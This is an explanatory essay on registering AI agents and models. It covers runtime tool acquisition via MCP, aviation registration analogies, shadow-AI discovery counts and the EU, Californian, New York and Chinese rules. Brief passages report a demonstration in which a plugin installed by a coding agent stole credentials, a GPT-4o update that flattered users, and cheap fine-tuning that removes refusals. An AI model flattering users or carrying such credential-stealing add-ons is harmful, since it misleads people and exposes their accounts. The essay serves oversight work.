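# What to Register When AI Agents Acquire Tools and Data at Runtime

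## Registers, inventories and the parts of a running agent

A register is a list that a state or an organisation keeps for oversight, and being on it carries duties. States register aircraft, companies and medicines, for example. An inventory is an organisation's own list of what it has, whether or not any outside duty comes with it. Governments and firms have begun to keep both for artificial intelligence. Whoever sets one up has to choose its unit of registration, the kind of thing that gets one entry. They need a rule for what counts as one thing, and a rule for when a change makes it a different thing that needs a new entry.

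Both rules are easy to write for objects that stay the same between entries, but AI agents can change during a task. An agent is an AI system (a trained model and the software around it) that chooses and carries out actions through tools in pursuit of a task. While working, it can take on a new tool, read a new collection of documents, move to a different model or start another agent. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a shared registry of agents, starts from this contrast with software packages and trained models, which stay fixed once published. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and calls "a static, registration-time inventory entry" the wrong instrument for agents. An ordinary model inventory records inputs, outputs and validation status as fixed attributes, but for an agent all three depend on what happens while it runs.

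*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) also warns that if a person must register each agent before it acts, people will skip the step, or it will become such a bottleneck that they run the agent outside the control.

These arguments are stronger against manual registration and entries that nobody updates than against registers in general. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* describes an Agent Registry that automatically registers agents running on supported Google services, while agents hosted elsewhere have to be entered manually. Even a system that checks each action individually has to look up whose agent it is and what it may do. It is still an open question what each entry should describe.

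### What registration is for

*AI Model Registries* (2024) argues for state registers of the most advanced models and says the benefits include visibility for regulators, support for legal action and a base for later rules. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) considers agents instead and identifies attribution, certification and incident handling as purposes. For an overseer using a register entry, these purposes amount to five tasks.

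An overseer uses a register to find the systems in use, because it can't inspect an agent it doesn't know about. The register also shows who answers for each system. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates, which tie a car to a driver, and add that the name could be visible only to authorised parties, for instance when legal action requires it. An entry can also hold the result of an assessment made before use, such as a certificate covering the data an agent collects, the tools it can reach and the autonomy it may exercise. When somebody finds a fault, the register shows where to send a warning or a recall notice. Finally, it can help an overseer identify what to switch off when a system has to be stopped.

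These jobs may need different register entries. A warning about a faulty model has to reach everyone who runs that model, while an order to halt a mistaken payment has to reach one running copy.

### How aviation registers both a type and an aircraft

US aviation law deals with this by keeping several entries for one machine. Under the U.S. Code's section on type certificates (2019), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design that performs properly and meets the safety standards. Engines and propellers get their own type certificates. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues when the aircraft conforms to its type and an inspection shows it is safe to operate. The owner must also register the aircraft, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows registration only in the owner's legal name. According to the FAA's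 *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the resulting database holds the registration number, a complete description of the aircraft, and the owner's name and address.

Type records and individual records serve different purposes. If a propeller hub fails, the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (the eCFR is the online text of US federal regulations) requires the holder of the type certificate to report the failure to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that a defect caused it. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design, it issues an order that the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* makes binding on anyone who operates one. The type determines which propellers the order covers, and the register identifies the owners to notify. A propeller remains subject to the order even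 if somebody has modified the area the order addresses. When a flight is overdue, the FAA uses the record of the individual aircraft, because the type is little help.

Aviation law also has a rule for when a changed design counts as a new type. It requires a new type certificate if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning. For a smaller change, the FAA can issue a supplemental certificate that covers the change and leaves the original certificate in force. So a design needs a new certificate when the old assessment is no longer good evidence of compliance, regardless of how many parts have changed.

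An aircraft keeps the same engine throughout a flight, but an agent can change its parts between one action and the next, which weakens the comparison.

### The parts of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as a model that works for a user by calling tools in a loop. Seven parts make up or surround that loop, and each can change without anyone editing the agent's code.

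The model is the trained network that reads the text so far and produces the next step. An outside provider typically controls it. *Recursive Governance* points out that an institution can therefore validate a model one day and run on materially different weights (the numbers that make up the network) the next, with no change event in its own records.

The prompt is the text that sets out the model's role, rules and tools. The developer writes much of it, but some comes from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues count tool descriptions as outside instructions, along with "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They liken this to a program that loads new code while running, a problem that computer security has never fully solved. An agent that can execute code may also rewrite its own prompt or build new, lasting tools for itself, according to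 *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026).

A tool server is a program that offers an agent actions or data. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). The official overview from Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, which runs one client for each server. A server can run on the same machine as the host or be reached over the internet. It can offer tools (functions that do something), resources (data to read) and ready-made prompts. The client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and input specification. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the combined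 list to the model, which picks tools from it.

That list can change at any time. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a page for Python developers, gives the example of a server for tracking project tasks that offers a tool for switching on reporting. When an agent calls this tool, the server adds a second tool that produces reports, and a client that requests the list again will find it there, even though nobody has changed the agent. Servers can send notices of such changes, but only to clients that have asked for them, and the protocol does not guarantee delivery. If a server runs as several copies with no shared channel, a client listening to one copy never receives notice of a change made on another, and no error appears.

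The July 2026 version of MCP also removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now self-contained. No required event marks when an agent connects to a server, so an overseer who wants to record this must monitor individual calls. The new version makes that easier for remote servers because the tool's name is now in a header that a company's gateway can read without opening the message.

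How freely an agent can acquire tools depends on its design. *Diviner* (2026) describes a system of agents that diagnose faults in large computing infrastructure. A worker agent in this system may search for and attach another tool mid-task, but the tool must come from a registry and is attached only to that worker. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a checkpoint that classifies each newly discovered tool and sets limits on it before any agent can use it. An agent with neither arrangement accepts whatever tools its servers offer.

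A retrieval store is a collection of documents or records that an agent searches while it works. Its contents change whenever someone, possibly at another company, adds or edits a document, but its name and address stay the same.

Memory is what the agent keeps from earlier steps and tasks. Running the agent changes its memory, so two copies that start out identical become different. This is one reason Chan and colleagues treat each agent instance, one running copy for a particular user, as a separate entity with its own interaction history, tools and memory. Instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

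Credentials are the keys and tokens that give an agent access to other services. Google Cloud keeps them in a component separate from the agent, where an administrator can manage them without opening the agent's code. Changing credentials can also change the list of tools, since an MCP server may show more or fewer tools depending on the user's permissions.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It may have its own model, tools and memory. *Recursive Governance* warns that when agents hand work to one another, the result can depend on agents that the first one did not configure and has no information about.

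Google's registry keeps separate entries for agents, MCP servers, skills and endpoints (the web addresses that agents call), and treats them differently. An agent's identifier never changes, even if its code or the machines it runs on do. But when a developer edits a skill, the registry stores a new revision that nobody can alter afterwards. An overseer who reads only the agent's identifier can therefore confirm that it is the same agent as last month, but can't tell what has changed since.

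### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an agent that buys its office supplies and equipment. The company has approved three model versions for it. The agent may use any of ten optional tool servers (mail, payments, web search and so on) and any of four optional retrieval stores, including those for supplier contracts and past invoices. It may also start sub-agents.

If the agent runs one model at a time, and each server and store is either attached or not, there are 3 × 2¹⁰ × 2⁴ = 49,152 possible combinations. If it has one sub-agent with the same options, the two together have about 2.4 billion. Neither figure includes changes inside a part, such as a new tool on the mail server or a new invoice in the store.

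Suppose that on an ordinary morning an employee asks the agent for forty desk chairs. The agent searches the web and the store of contracts, finds no supplier under contract, and starts a sub-agent to collect prices by email. While the sub-agent waits for replies, the mail server's operator adds a tool that forwards entire mailboxes. The first agent then attaches the payments server and pays a deposit. By noon the company has run two agents in at least four configurations, although nobody there has edited any code. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompts, tools, data stores, memory and limits in force at one time.

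### Six tests for a unit of registration

An overseer could register the model, the system with its purpose, the configuration, the permissions, the running instance, or the party accountable for it. Six tests apply to each.

One test of a unit of registration is whether it covers what is in use. A register can be accurate in every entry and still miss most of what is running, particularly where staff use AI without approval. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that a control system limited to known agents governs only "the compliant subset", which is the less interesting one. In the purchasing example, this means checking whether the sub-agent and the mailbox tool fall under any entry.

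Whether a part of a running agent can be registered depends partly on whether it lasts long enough for somebody to record it. The FAA had a similar problem when Congress told it to lengthen registration for noncommercial aircraft only. It had no list of these aircraft, and the FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) explains that such a list is hard to keep because the same aircraft may fly commercially on one flight and privately on another. The FAA gave up the distinction and lengthened registration for everyone. The problem is worse for a sub-agent that exists for four minutes.

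An American aircraft displays its registration number, and under the U.S. Code (2014) the operator must produce the registration certificate when a law enforcement officer asks. Outsiders who deal with the purchasing agent have less information to check. Its MCP requests should include the client software's name and version, unless someone has configured the client to omit them. Those fields exist for debugging and compatibility, and they do not identify the model that is running or list what else the agent has attached.

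The unit of registration should track possible harm, so that a new entry is required when, and only when, the things that could go wrong have changed. Attaching a payments server lets the agent spend money, so it should require a new entry. Adding one more paid invoice to a store of thousands will rarely change what could go wrong, so it usually should not. A unit fails this test if it doesn't require a new entry for the payments server, or if it requires one for the invoice.

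A registration should lead to someone who answers for the agent, but it need not establish legal responsibility. Aircraft registration is not evidence of ownership when ownership is in dispute, yet investigators still use it to find a person to question. Chan and colleagues similarly say that linking an agent to one legal person is useful even where the employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its actions and the corporation might share the blame.

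The choice of what unit to register should also take into account the effort of keeping its records current. The aircraft register long relied on owners to report sales, deaths, scrapped aircraft and changes of address. Many did not, and by 2010 about a third of its 357,000 records were inaccurate. The FAA compared its existing reporting scheme with three schemes under which registrations would expire unless owners renewed them.

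| Scheme | Estimated cost over 20 years | Records in error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reports from owners | $8.4 million | 36.5% |
| Renewal every 7 years | $7.5 million | 21.7% |
| Renewal every 5 years | $13.8 million | 12.5% |
| Renewal every 3 years | $29.9 million | 5.7% |

Even the seven-year scheme did better than voluntary reporting on both counts, but going from seven years to three quadrupled the cost. The FAA chose three years in 2010 and moved to seven in 2022, when it also gained the power to make owners re-register at any time if their details prove wrong. These calculations all assume that a record can go years between checks, but the purchasing agent and its sub-agent together went through at least four configurations before noon.

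## What discovery studies find when they count AI in use

In August 2026 a Fortune 500 company switched on a tool that searches its computers for AI agents. The company had approved 300, but the tool found 18,000. CrowdStrike, the security company that makes the tool, opened its annual conference with this case, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026).

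If the 300 and the 18,000 count the same kind of thing, a register built from the company's approvals would have covered one agent in sixty. But neither Columbus nor CrowdStrike's announcement defines an agent. The agents on the company's computers included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro, all products that write software. A company may approve such a product once and let thousands of people install it. If the 300 are products and the 18,000 are copies on laptops, one approved product on 6,000 laptops would make up a third of the total without anyone breaking a rule. If the 300 are also copies, the other 17,700 had no approval. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 were shadow AI, which is AI that people use inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge.

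The company is also a single customer that a seller of discovery tools picked for a keynote speech, so its ratio can't represent companies in general. Other studies have larger samples, but most are also unclear about what they count as one item.

### Endpoint sensors

CrowdStrike's tool is an endpoint sensor, a security program that runs on each laptop or server and records what other programs do. It can recognise an agent by its files or by the process it starts. CrowdStrike (2026) promises a live inventory of "every running and dormant agent" (dormant agents are those nobody is currently running) on Windows and macOS, including who deployed each one. Columbus describes the 18,000 as active, so it is unclear whether they include a coding agent that somebody tried once in the spring. It is also unclear whether an agent that starts five sub-agents counts as one agent or six.

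In an earlier announcement in March, CrowdStrike (2026) reported more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices and nearly 160 million "unique application instances". Both totals came from the same sensors, and they work out to about 89,000 instances per application. Both may be correct, but only the first is close to the size of a list that a person could review.

An endpoint sensor can find things that leave little trace elsewhere. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository, and the plugin set up a tool server on the same laptop. The server then stole credentials every time the agent called a tool. A monitor that read only the agent's prompts would not have flagged the plugin. But a sensor covers only the machines it is installed on, so it misses an employee's own phone and any agent that runs entirely on a supplier's computers.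 CrowdStrike sells other products for agents of that kind.

### Traffic logs and records of access

Many companies send their staff's web traffic through a proxy, a server that logs which device or account contacted which address. An analyst can compare the logged connections with a list of known AI services and work out how many users and services there are. The log misses models that run on a laptop and anything staff do over a home connection. It may also miss AI inside software the company already has. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) gives the example of a marketing manager who switches on an AI feature in a product the company pays for. The traffic may then go to the same address as before.

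Monitoring inside the browser gives more detail. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) counts conversations using data from LayerX, a browser security company. The average user had 36. The less active half had 12 or fewer each, while the top 5% had at least 144. The top 5% therefore had at least a fifth of all conversations and the less active half at most a sixth, so a count of users hides large differences in use. The number of users also depends on the length of the period measured. About 18% of employees wrote prompts in a given week, but nearly 48% did over the longest period in the data.

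A different kind of record comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. Adebayo describes an employee adding a meeting assistant and clicking "Allow" when it asks for access to files or a calendar. The service that holds the data then records this grant, including the app, the account and the access allowed. Each grant covers one account and one app. Grants outlast the tasks they serve, so they are easier to count than running agents. But a chatbot needs no grant from the company if an employee opens it with a personal account and pastes in text by hand. A grant also shows only what the app may do, so an overseer needs other logs to learn what it did.

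Reco, which sells security software for online applications, has published the best-known figures from this kind of data. Its report *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, and says four in five AI tools run without oversight from the IT department. By contrast, organisations had authorised 79% of their online software overall. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* adds that the AI tools include browser extensions and MCP servers, so a "tool" here can be a whole application or a small add-on to one. Reco's summary does not state how many customers the figures cover. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* says the data came from large enterprises, which seems inconsistent with a rate for small and mid-size firms.

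A rate that counts distinct tools per 1,000 employees can mislead, because it would tend to be higher at small firms even if their staff were no more likely to use unapproved AI. A firm of 20 people with eight tools has a rate of 400. A firm of 10,000 people with 400 tools has a rate of only 40, because so many of its staff use the same ones.

*New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises* (Bailiff-Gush, 2025), a study by Reco, combines telemetry with audit logs from customers' online software. At companies with 11 to 50 workers, it found 269 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees and that 27% of employees used unsanctioned tools. Since 269 per 1,000 is 26.9%, the two findings may be a single measurement, reported once as tools and once as people. They could also agree by chance, and nobody outside Reco can tell which without a definition of a tool.

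The study's more useful finding for a register is that unsanctioned applications stayed in use for more than 400 days on average. An annual inventory could list most such applications, though it would miss nearly every sub-agent.

### Scans of code and of the internet

A company can also search its own code for agent libraries, calls to model providers, and settings files that name tool servers. This is a good way to find software the company wrote itself, such as the purchasing agent, even before the agent has run. The search counts repositories or packages, and one repository may have ten thousand running copies or none. The code also does not show which tools an agent will pick up later.

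Reco examined the published code of 500 MCP servers on npm, a public library of software packages. Half could run commands on the host machine, and 40% of the 500 could also read local files and send data over the network. These figures cover servers available for download and do not show how many companies installed any of them.

Researchers find running tool servers by scanning the internet. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for traces of MCP using two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates, each a combination of internet address and port. They then sent every candidate an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. When they checked 100 of these by hand, 99 were real MCP servers.

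So the scan was accurate about what each address was, but some addresses lead to the same service. Zhou and colleagues later examined 1,118 servers that let new clients register themselves, and removed 387 as redundant because their addresses overlapped or they were copies of the same service. If the same share of all entries were redundant, the 7,973 would shrink to about 5,200. The 1,118 were not a random sample, so the true figure could be quite different.

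*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew on eleven sources, including package libraries and MCP directories, and counted servers by web address. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. Using more sources did not produce a larger total, perhaps partly because Padilla's program read only a limited number of results per query. Padilla calls the 640 a conservative lower bound and cites an estimate of more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints from Censys, an internet-scanning company. Three other studies that Padilla reviews never contacted a live server. Li and Gao analysed registry entries, while VIPER-MCP and Hasan and colleagues analysed code repositories.

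| Study | What counts as one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Registry entry | 67,057 |
| VIPER-MCP | Code repository | 39,884 |
| Censys | Public endpoint | over 21,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live internet address and port | 7,973 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Open-source code repository | 1,899 |
| Padilla | Live web address | 640 |

None of these totals is the number of MCP servers in use. Internet scans can't reach servers that a host starts on the same machine or servers inside a company's private network, because neither kind has a public address. A scan also doesn't show which agents connect to a server. It might find the mail server that the purchasing agent uses, but it would not link that server to the agent or the company.

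Unlike the single counts, Padilla's repeated scans show how many servers stop responding over time. The third scan confirmed 464 servers, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online and remove them quickly, often on shared hosting platforms. Some of the 193 may only have been offline briefly, since one failed attempt looks the same as a deletion. Even so, a register of tool servers that relied on monthly scans would contain many dead entries and miss servers that came and went between scans.

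The two scans also seem to give conflicting results on security. Padilla found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, while Zhou and colleagues found about 70%. Padilla's method excluded servers that returned an authentication error, which would leave out many of the better-protected ones. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. Zhou and colleagues found no authentication at all on 40.55% of servers, and in the one scan for which Padilla reports a comparable number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential.

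### Asking people

A staff survey counts people who say they use AI. It can capture use on personal phones and home computers, where a company has no sensor. But employees may not admit to breaking a rule, or may not know that a product they use contains an agent. Surveys of executives are worse at measuring shadow AI, because executives often don't know about it. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells identity software, describes a stark divide between executives' confidence in agents and how employees actually use them.

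The largest executive survey here is IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026). It surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions between January and April 2026, mostly at large organisations. Unlike the other vendors' studies, it gives a definition of an agent, which is a system using AI that can start, coordinate or carry out a series of actions without much human involvement. The definition doesn't settle whether a thousand copies of one assistant count as one agent or a thousand. The executives expected an average of 1,661 agents per organisation by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies that they had about 1,200 when surveyed. But 70% of them said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it, so the 1,200 covers only agents that executives knew about or guessed at.

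The organisations had 33,500 employees on average, or about 36 agents per 1,000 employees. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike tells investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing unnamed outside research. That rate is about 2,500 times the first. Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the most likely reason is that the two rates count different things.

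IBM also says, in an explainer on the spread of agents within companies, that only 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. It attributes the figure to its Institute for Business Value but gives no sample or date. The figure is plausible given the other findings, but it probably reflects what respondents believe. A company can confirm that its inventory is complete only by searching for agents in some other way, and IBM doesn't say whether any of the 18% had done so. IBM sells software for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The explainer also repeats Salesforce's estimate that the average organisation uses 12 agents, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 by 2028.

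IBM Institute for Business Value's *Elusive threats, elastic defense* counts AI "solutions", yet another unit. The 1,000 executives it surveyed reported an average of 27 solutions from 10 vendors, and 76% said unsanctioned use was rising. IBM ran the survey with Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

### One workplace, four totals

Researchers comparing agents usually count products. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agent products, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Each product gets one entry, however many companies have bought it. The Index is therefore useful for questions about developers, and it found that most developers share little information about safety. But it can't show an overseer where a product is running or what a customer has connected to it, and it doesn't cover agents that companies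 build for themselves.

The total depends on the unit a study counts. For example, suppose the company with the purchasing agent has 200 employees and uses four AI products in a month.

- 150 people have a chat assistant on their laptops and hold 36 conversations each, the average in Akamai's report. Thirty of them also have personal accounts with the same assistant, through which they hold 900 of the 5,400 conversations.
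- 40 developers use a coding agent on two machines each and start 4,000 sessions.
- 60 people have added a meeting assistant to their browsers, each with an account, and record 600 meetings.
- The purchasing agent runs on one server under one account. It makes 500 purchases and starts one sub-agent for each, which gives 1,000 runs.

The company has approved everything except the meeting assistant and the personal accounts.

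| What counts as one | Total | Unapproved | Share unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Installation | 291 | 60 | 21% |
| Account | 281 | 90 | 32% |
| Session or run | 11,000 | 1,500 | 14% |

The total ranges from 4 to 11,000, and the unapproved share more than doubles between the lowest row and the highest. A count of installations misses the personal accounts because people use them through an approved program on the laptop. The worst error comes from mixing two rows. Someone who subtracts three approved products from 291 installations will report 288 unapproved agents, nearly five times the real number of unapproved installations. CrowdStrike's figures of 300 and 18,000 may or may not contain this error.

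Sensor data, audit logs and executives' own answers all suggest that approval lists leave out a good deal of the AI in use. Because these sources have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than any of their figures. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell a remedy. The internet scans are more open about their methods, but they can't correct the vendors' figures because they don't record whether anyone approved the servers they find. The size of the gap at a typical company is still unknown. To measure its own gap, an organisation would have to count the same unit in its search as in its register, over a stated period, and then match the two lists entry by entry.

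### Whether unapproved AI does more harm

The most widely repeated evidence on harm comes from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, conducted by the Ponemon Institute. IBM (2025) covered 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. One in five reported a breach due to shadow AI, and breaches cost organisations with high levels of shadow AI $670,000 more than those with little or none. Reco's press release instead presents the $670,000 as an excess over the global average. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports from the same study that shadow-AI incidents added $200,000 on average.

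The next edition, from IBM (2026), covered 602 organisations and put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of it, shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the year before. Cycode, a security vendor, gives the 43% as a share of breached organisations. Because one organisation can have many incidents, the share of incidents and the share of organisations could be quite different.

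Whichever reading is right, every organisation in both samples had already suffered a breach, so the study can compare costs among victims but can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. The cost difference may also have other causes. For example, a company that doesn't know what its staff have installed may also be slow to notice an intruder.

Approved systems fail as well. In IBM's 2026 study, more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Approving the AI product would not by itself have prevented either. Technology leaders surveyed by the IBM Institute for Business Value reported an average of 54 incidents with AI agents in a year, 37% of which led mainly to data exposure or a security breach. The survey doesn't separate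 approved agents from others, and IBM warns that the associations it found don't prove causation.

The number of exposed items is a poor guide to the damage they could do, because a count treats every item equally. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open MCP servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, open by mistake, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

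The two differ in the data and actions that each server makes available. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that companies should first identify their agents and "then map them to their effective permissions". Most of the counts above do not include that second step. In the worked example, the purchasing agent counts as approved in every row, although it can spend the company's money and its mail server has just gained a tool that forwards entire mailboxes.

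## Registering models and their measured abilities

All 11,000 sessions at the company just described could run on two or three models, so an overseer who registers models instead of agents has a much shorter list. Some governments do something similar. Each entry needs an identifier, and the type available depends on who holds the model's weights.

### Hashes and version names

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. A matching hash therefore proves that a company has the registered file, but not who trained the model or how it behaves. A hash can also be too sensitive. Storing the weights in a less precise number format to save memory changes the hash, although the model may behave almost exactly as before.

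Most companies don't have the weights of the strongest models. They send text to the provider's computers and get back text and a version name. The name shows only how the provider labelled the reply. Providers often offer a dated name for a fixed version and a general name for whichever version they currently recommend, so a company that uses the general name can get a different model from one day to the next. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the product was called GPT-4o throughout.

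A hosted model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced several weeks of worse answers from Claude models to faults in the servers and software that ran them. A hash of the weights would not have revealed those faults. Even if a provider published hashes, its customers would still have to trust that it was running the registered weights.

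### Four premises behind model registration

The case for registering models starts with how few advanced ones there are, though the number depends on where a regulator sets the threshold. The EU sets one at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months because it reflects the technology of 2023. A regulator can still manage tens of entries.

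What counts as one model is less clear. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Google published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones for models in the same family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base for Sol, OpenAI may not have had to publish a second one. Adding the 39 summaries to the 20 missing ones therefore doesn't give the number of models on the market.

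There are also few developers, so they are easy to contact. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, names seven companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But even a short list can have important gaps. AIAL found a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and several others had recently released models.

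Another premise is that training a large model leaves records with data centres and chip sellers, because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Developers can also estimate the compute in advance, so a law can require notice before the model is finished. In practice, regulators mostly depend on what developers tell them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), an estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ in good faith and fall below the threshold. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

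Changing a finished model takes much less computation than training one and leaves far less evidence. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Training it further on 100 million tokens, which could be enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, takes only 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. This modification would fall short of that threshold by a factor of about 55,000.

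The best-supported premise is that a fault in a model can reach every product built on it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the harm "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software for screening job applicants. The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the software's accuracy changes significantly although the retailer has done nothing. If the new model has a fault, one registry entry identifies the fault for every vendor that uses that model.

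The warning still has to reach those vendors and their customers. A regulator with only a list of models can't look them up the way the FAA can look up aircraft owners in its register. It has to rely on the developer to know its customers, and on those customers to know their own.

### What current laws list

The EU comes closest to a true register of models. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train, can generate language, images or video, and can do a broad range of tasks. At 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The notice includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, for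 example by submitting benchmark results, and the Commission may designate other models on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, fining providers up to 3% of their global turnover or having models recalled, as set out in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of recalls. But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern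 mit Modell-Rückruf*, although anyone carrying out a recall would need to know this.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's upper threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must publish a report for each model that includes its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These reporting duties are already in effect, according to National Law Review. Each developer publishes the reports on its own website, and the law doesn't require any state office to list the models. Large developers also decide, in their own safety frameworks, when a modified model has changed enough to need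 a new report.

New York will keep an official list of developers, not models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act uses California's thresholds and requires similar reports on each model. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. It doesn't have to name any models, though the new office that receives it may ask for more information. Failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

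China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a list that names each model and the company that filed it. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 applications that call a model someone else had filed. Those applications must display the model's name and filing number, so the public can tell which model a product uses. The American and European rules don't provide this link. The measures don't cover AI that a company uses only internally, so the purchasing agent would not need a filing.

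| Law | One filing or report for each | A new one when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model with systemic risk | Another model meets the condition |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier model | The developer releases a new or substantially modified model |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027), disclosure statement | Large developer | Two years pass, a model changes owner, or the reported details change materially |
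| Interim Measures (China) | Public service | A company launches another covered service |

### Registering by ability

Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount. A regulator could instead register models by their results on tests of ability in areas such as hacking or biology. A model would need an entry once it passed a set level on one of these tests, and a new entry when it passed a higher level. This could cover a small model that is good at breaking into computers and leave out a larger one that isn't.

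SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require large developers to define thresholds for dangerous abilities and to test for them. The risks covered include cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with biological weapons. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so two models in the same category may have passed different tests.

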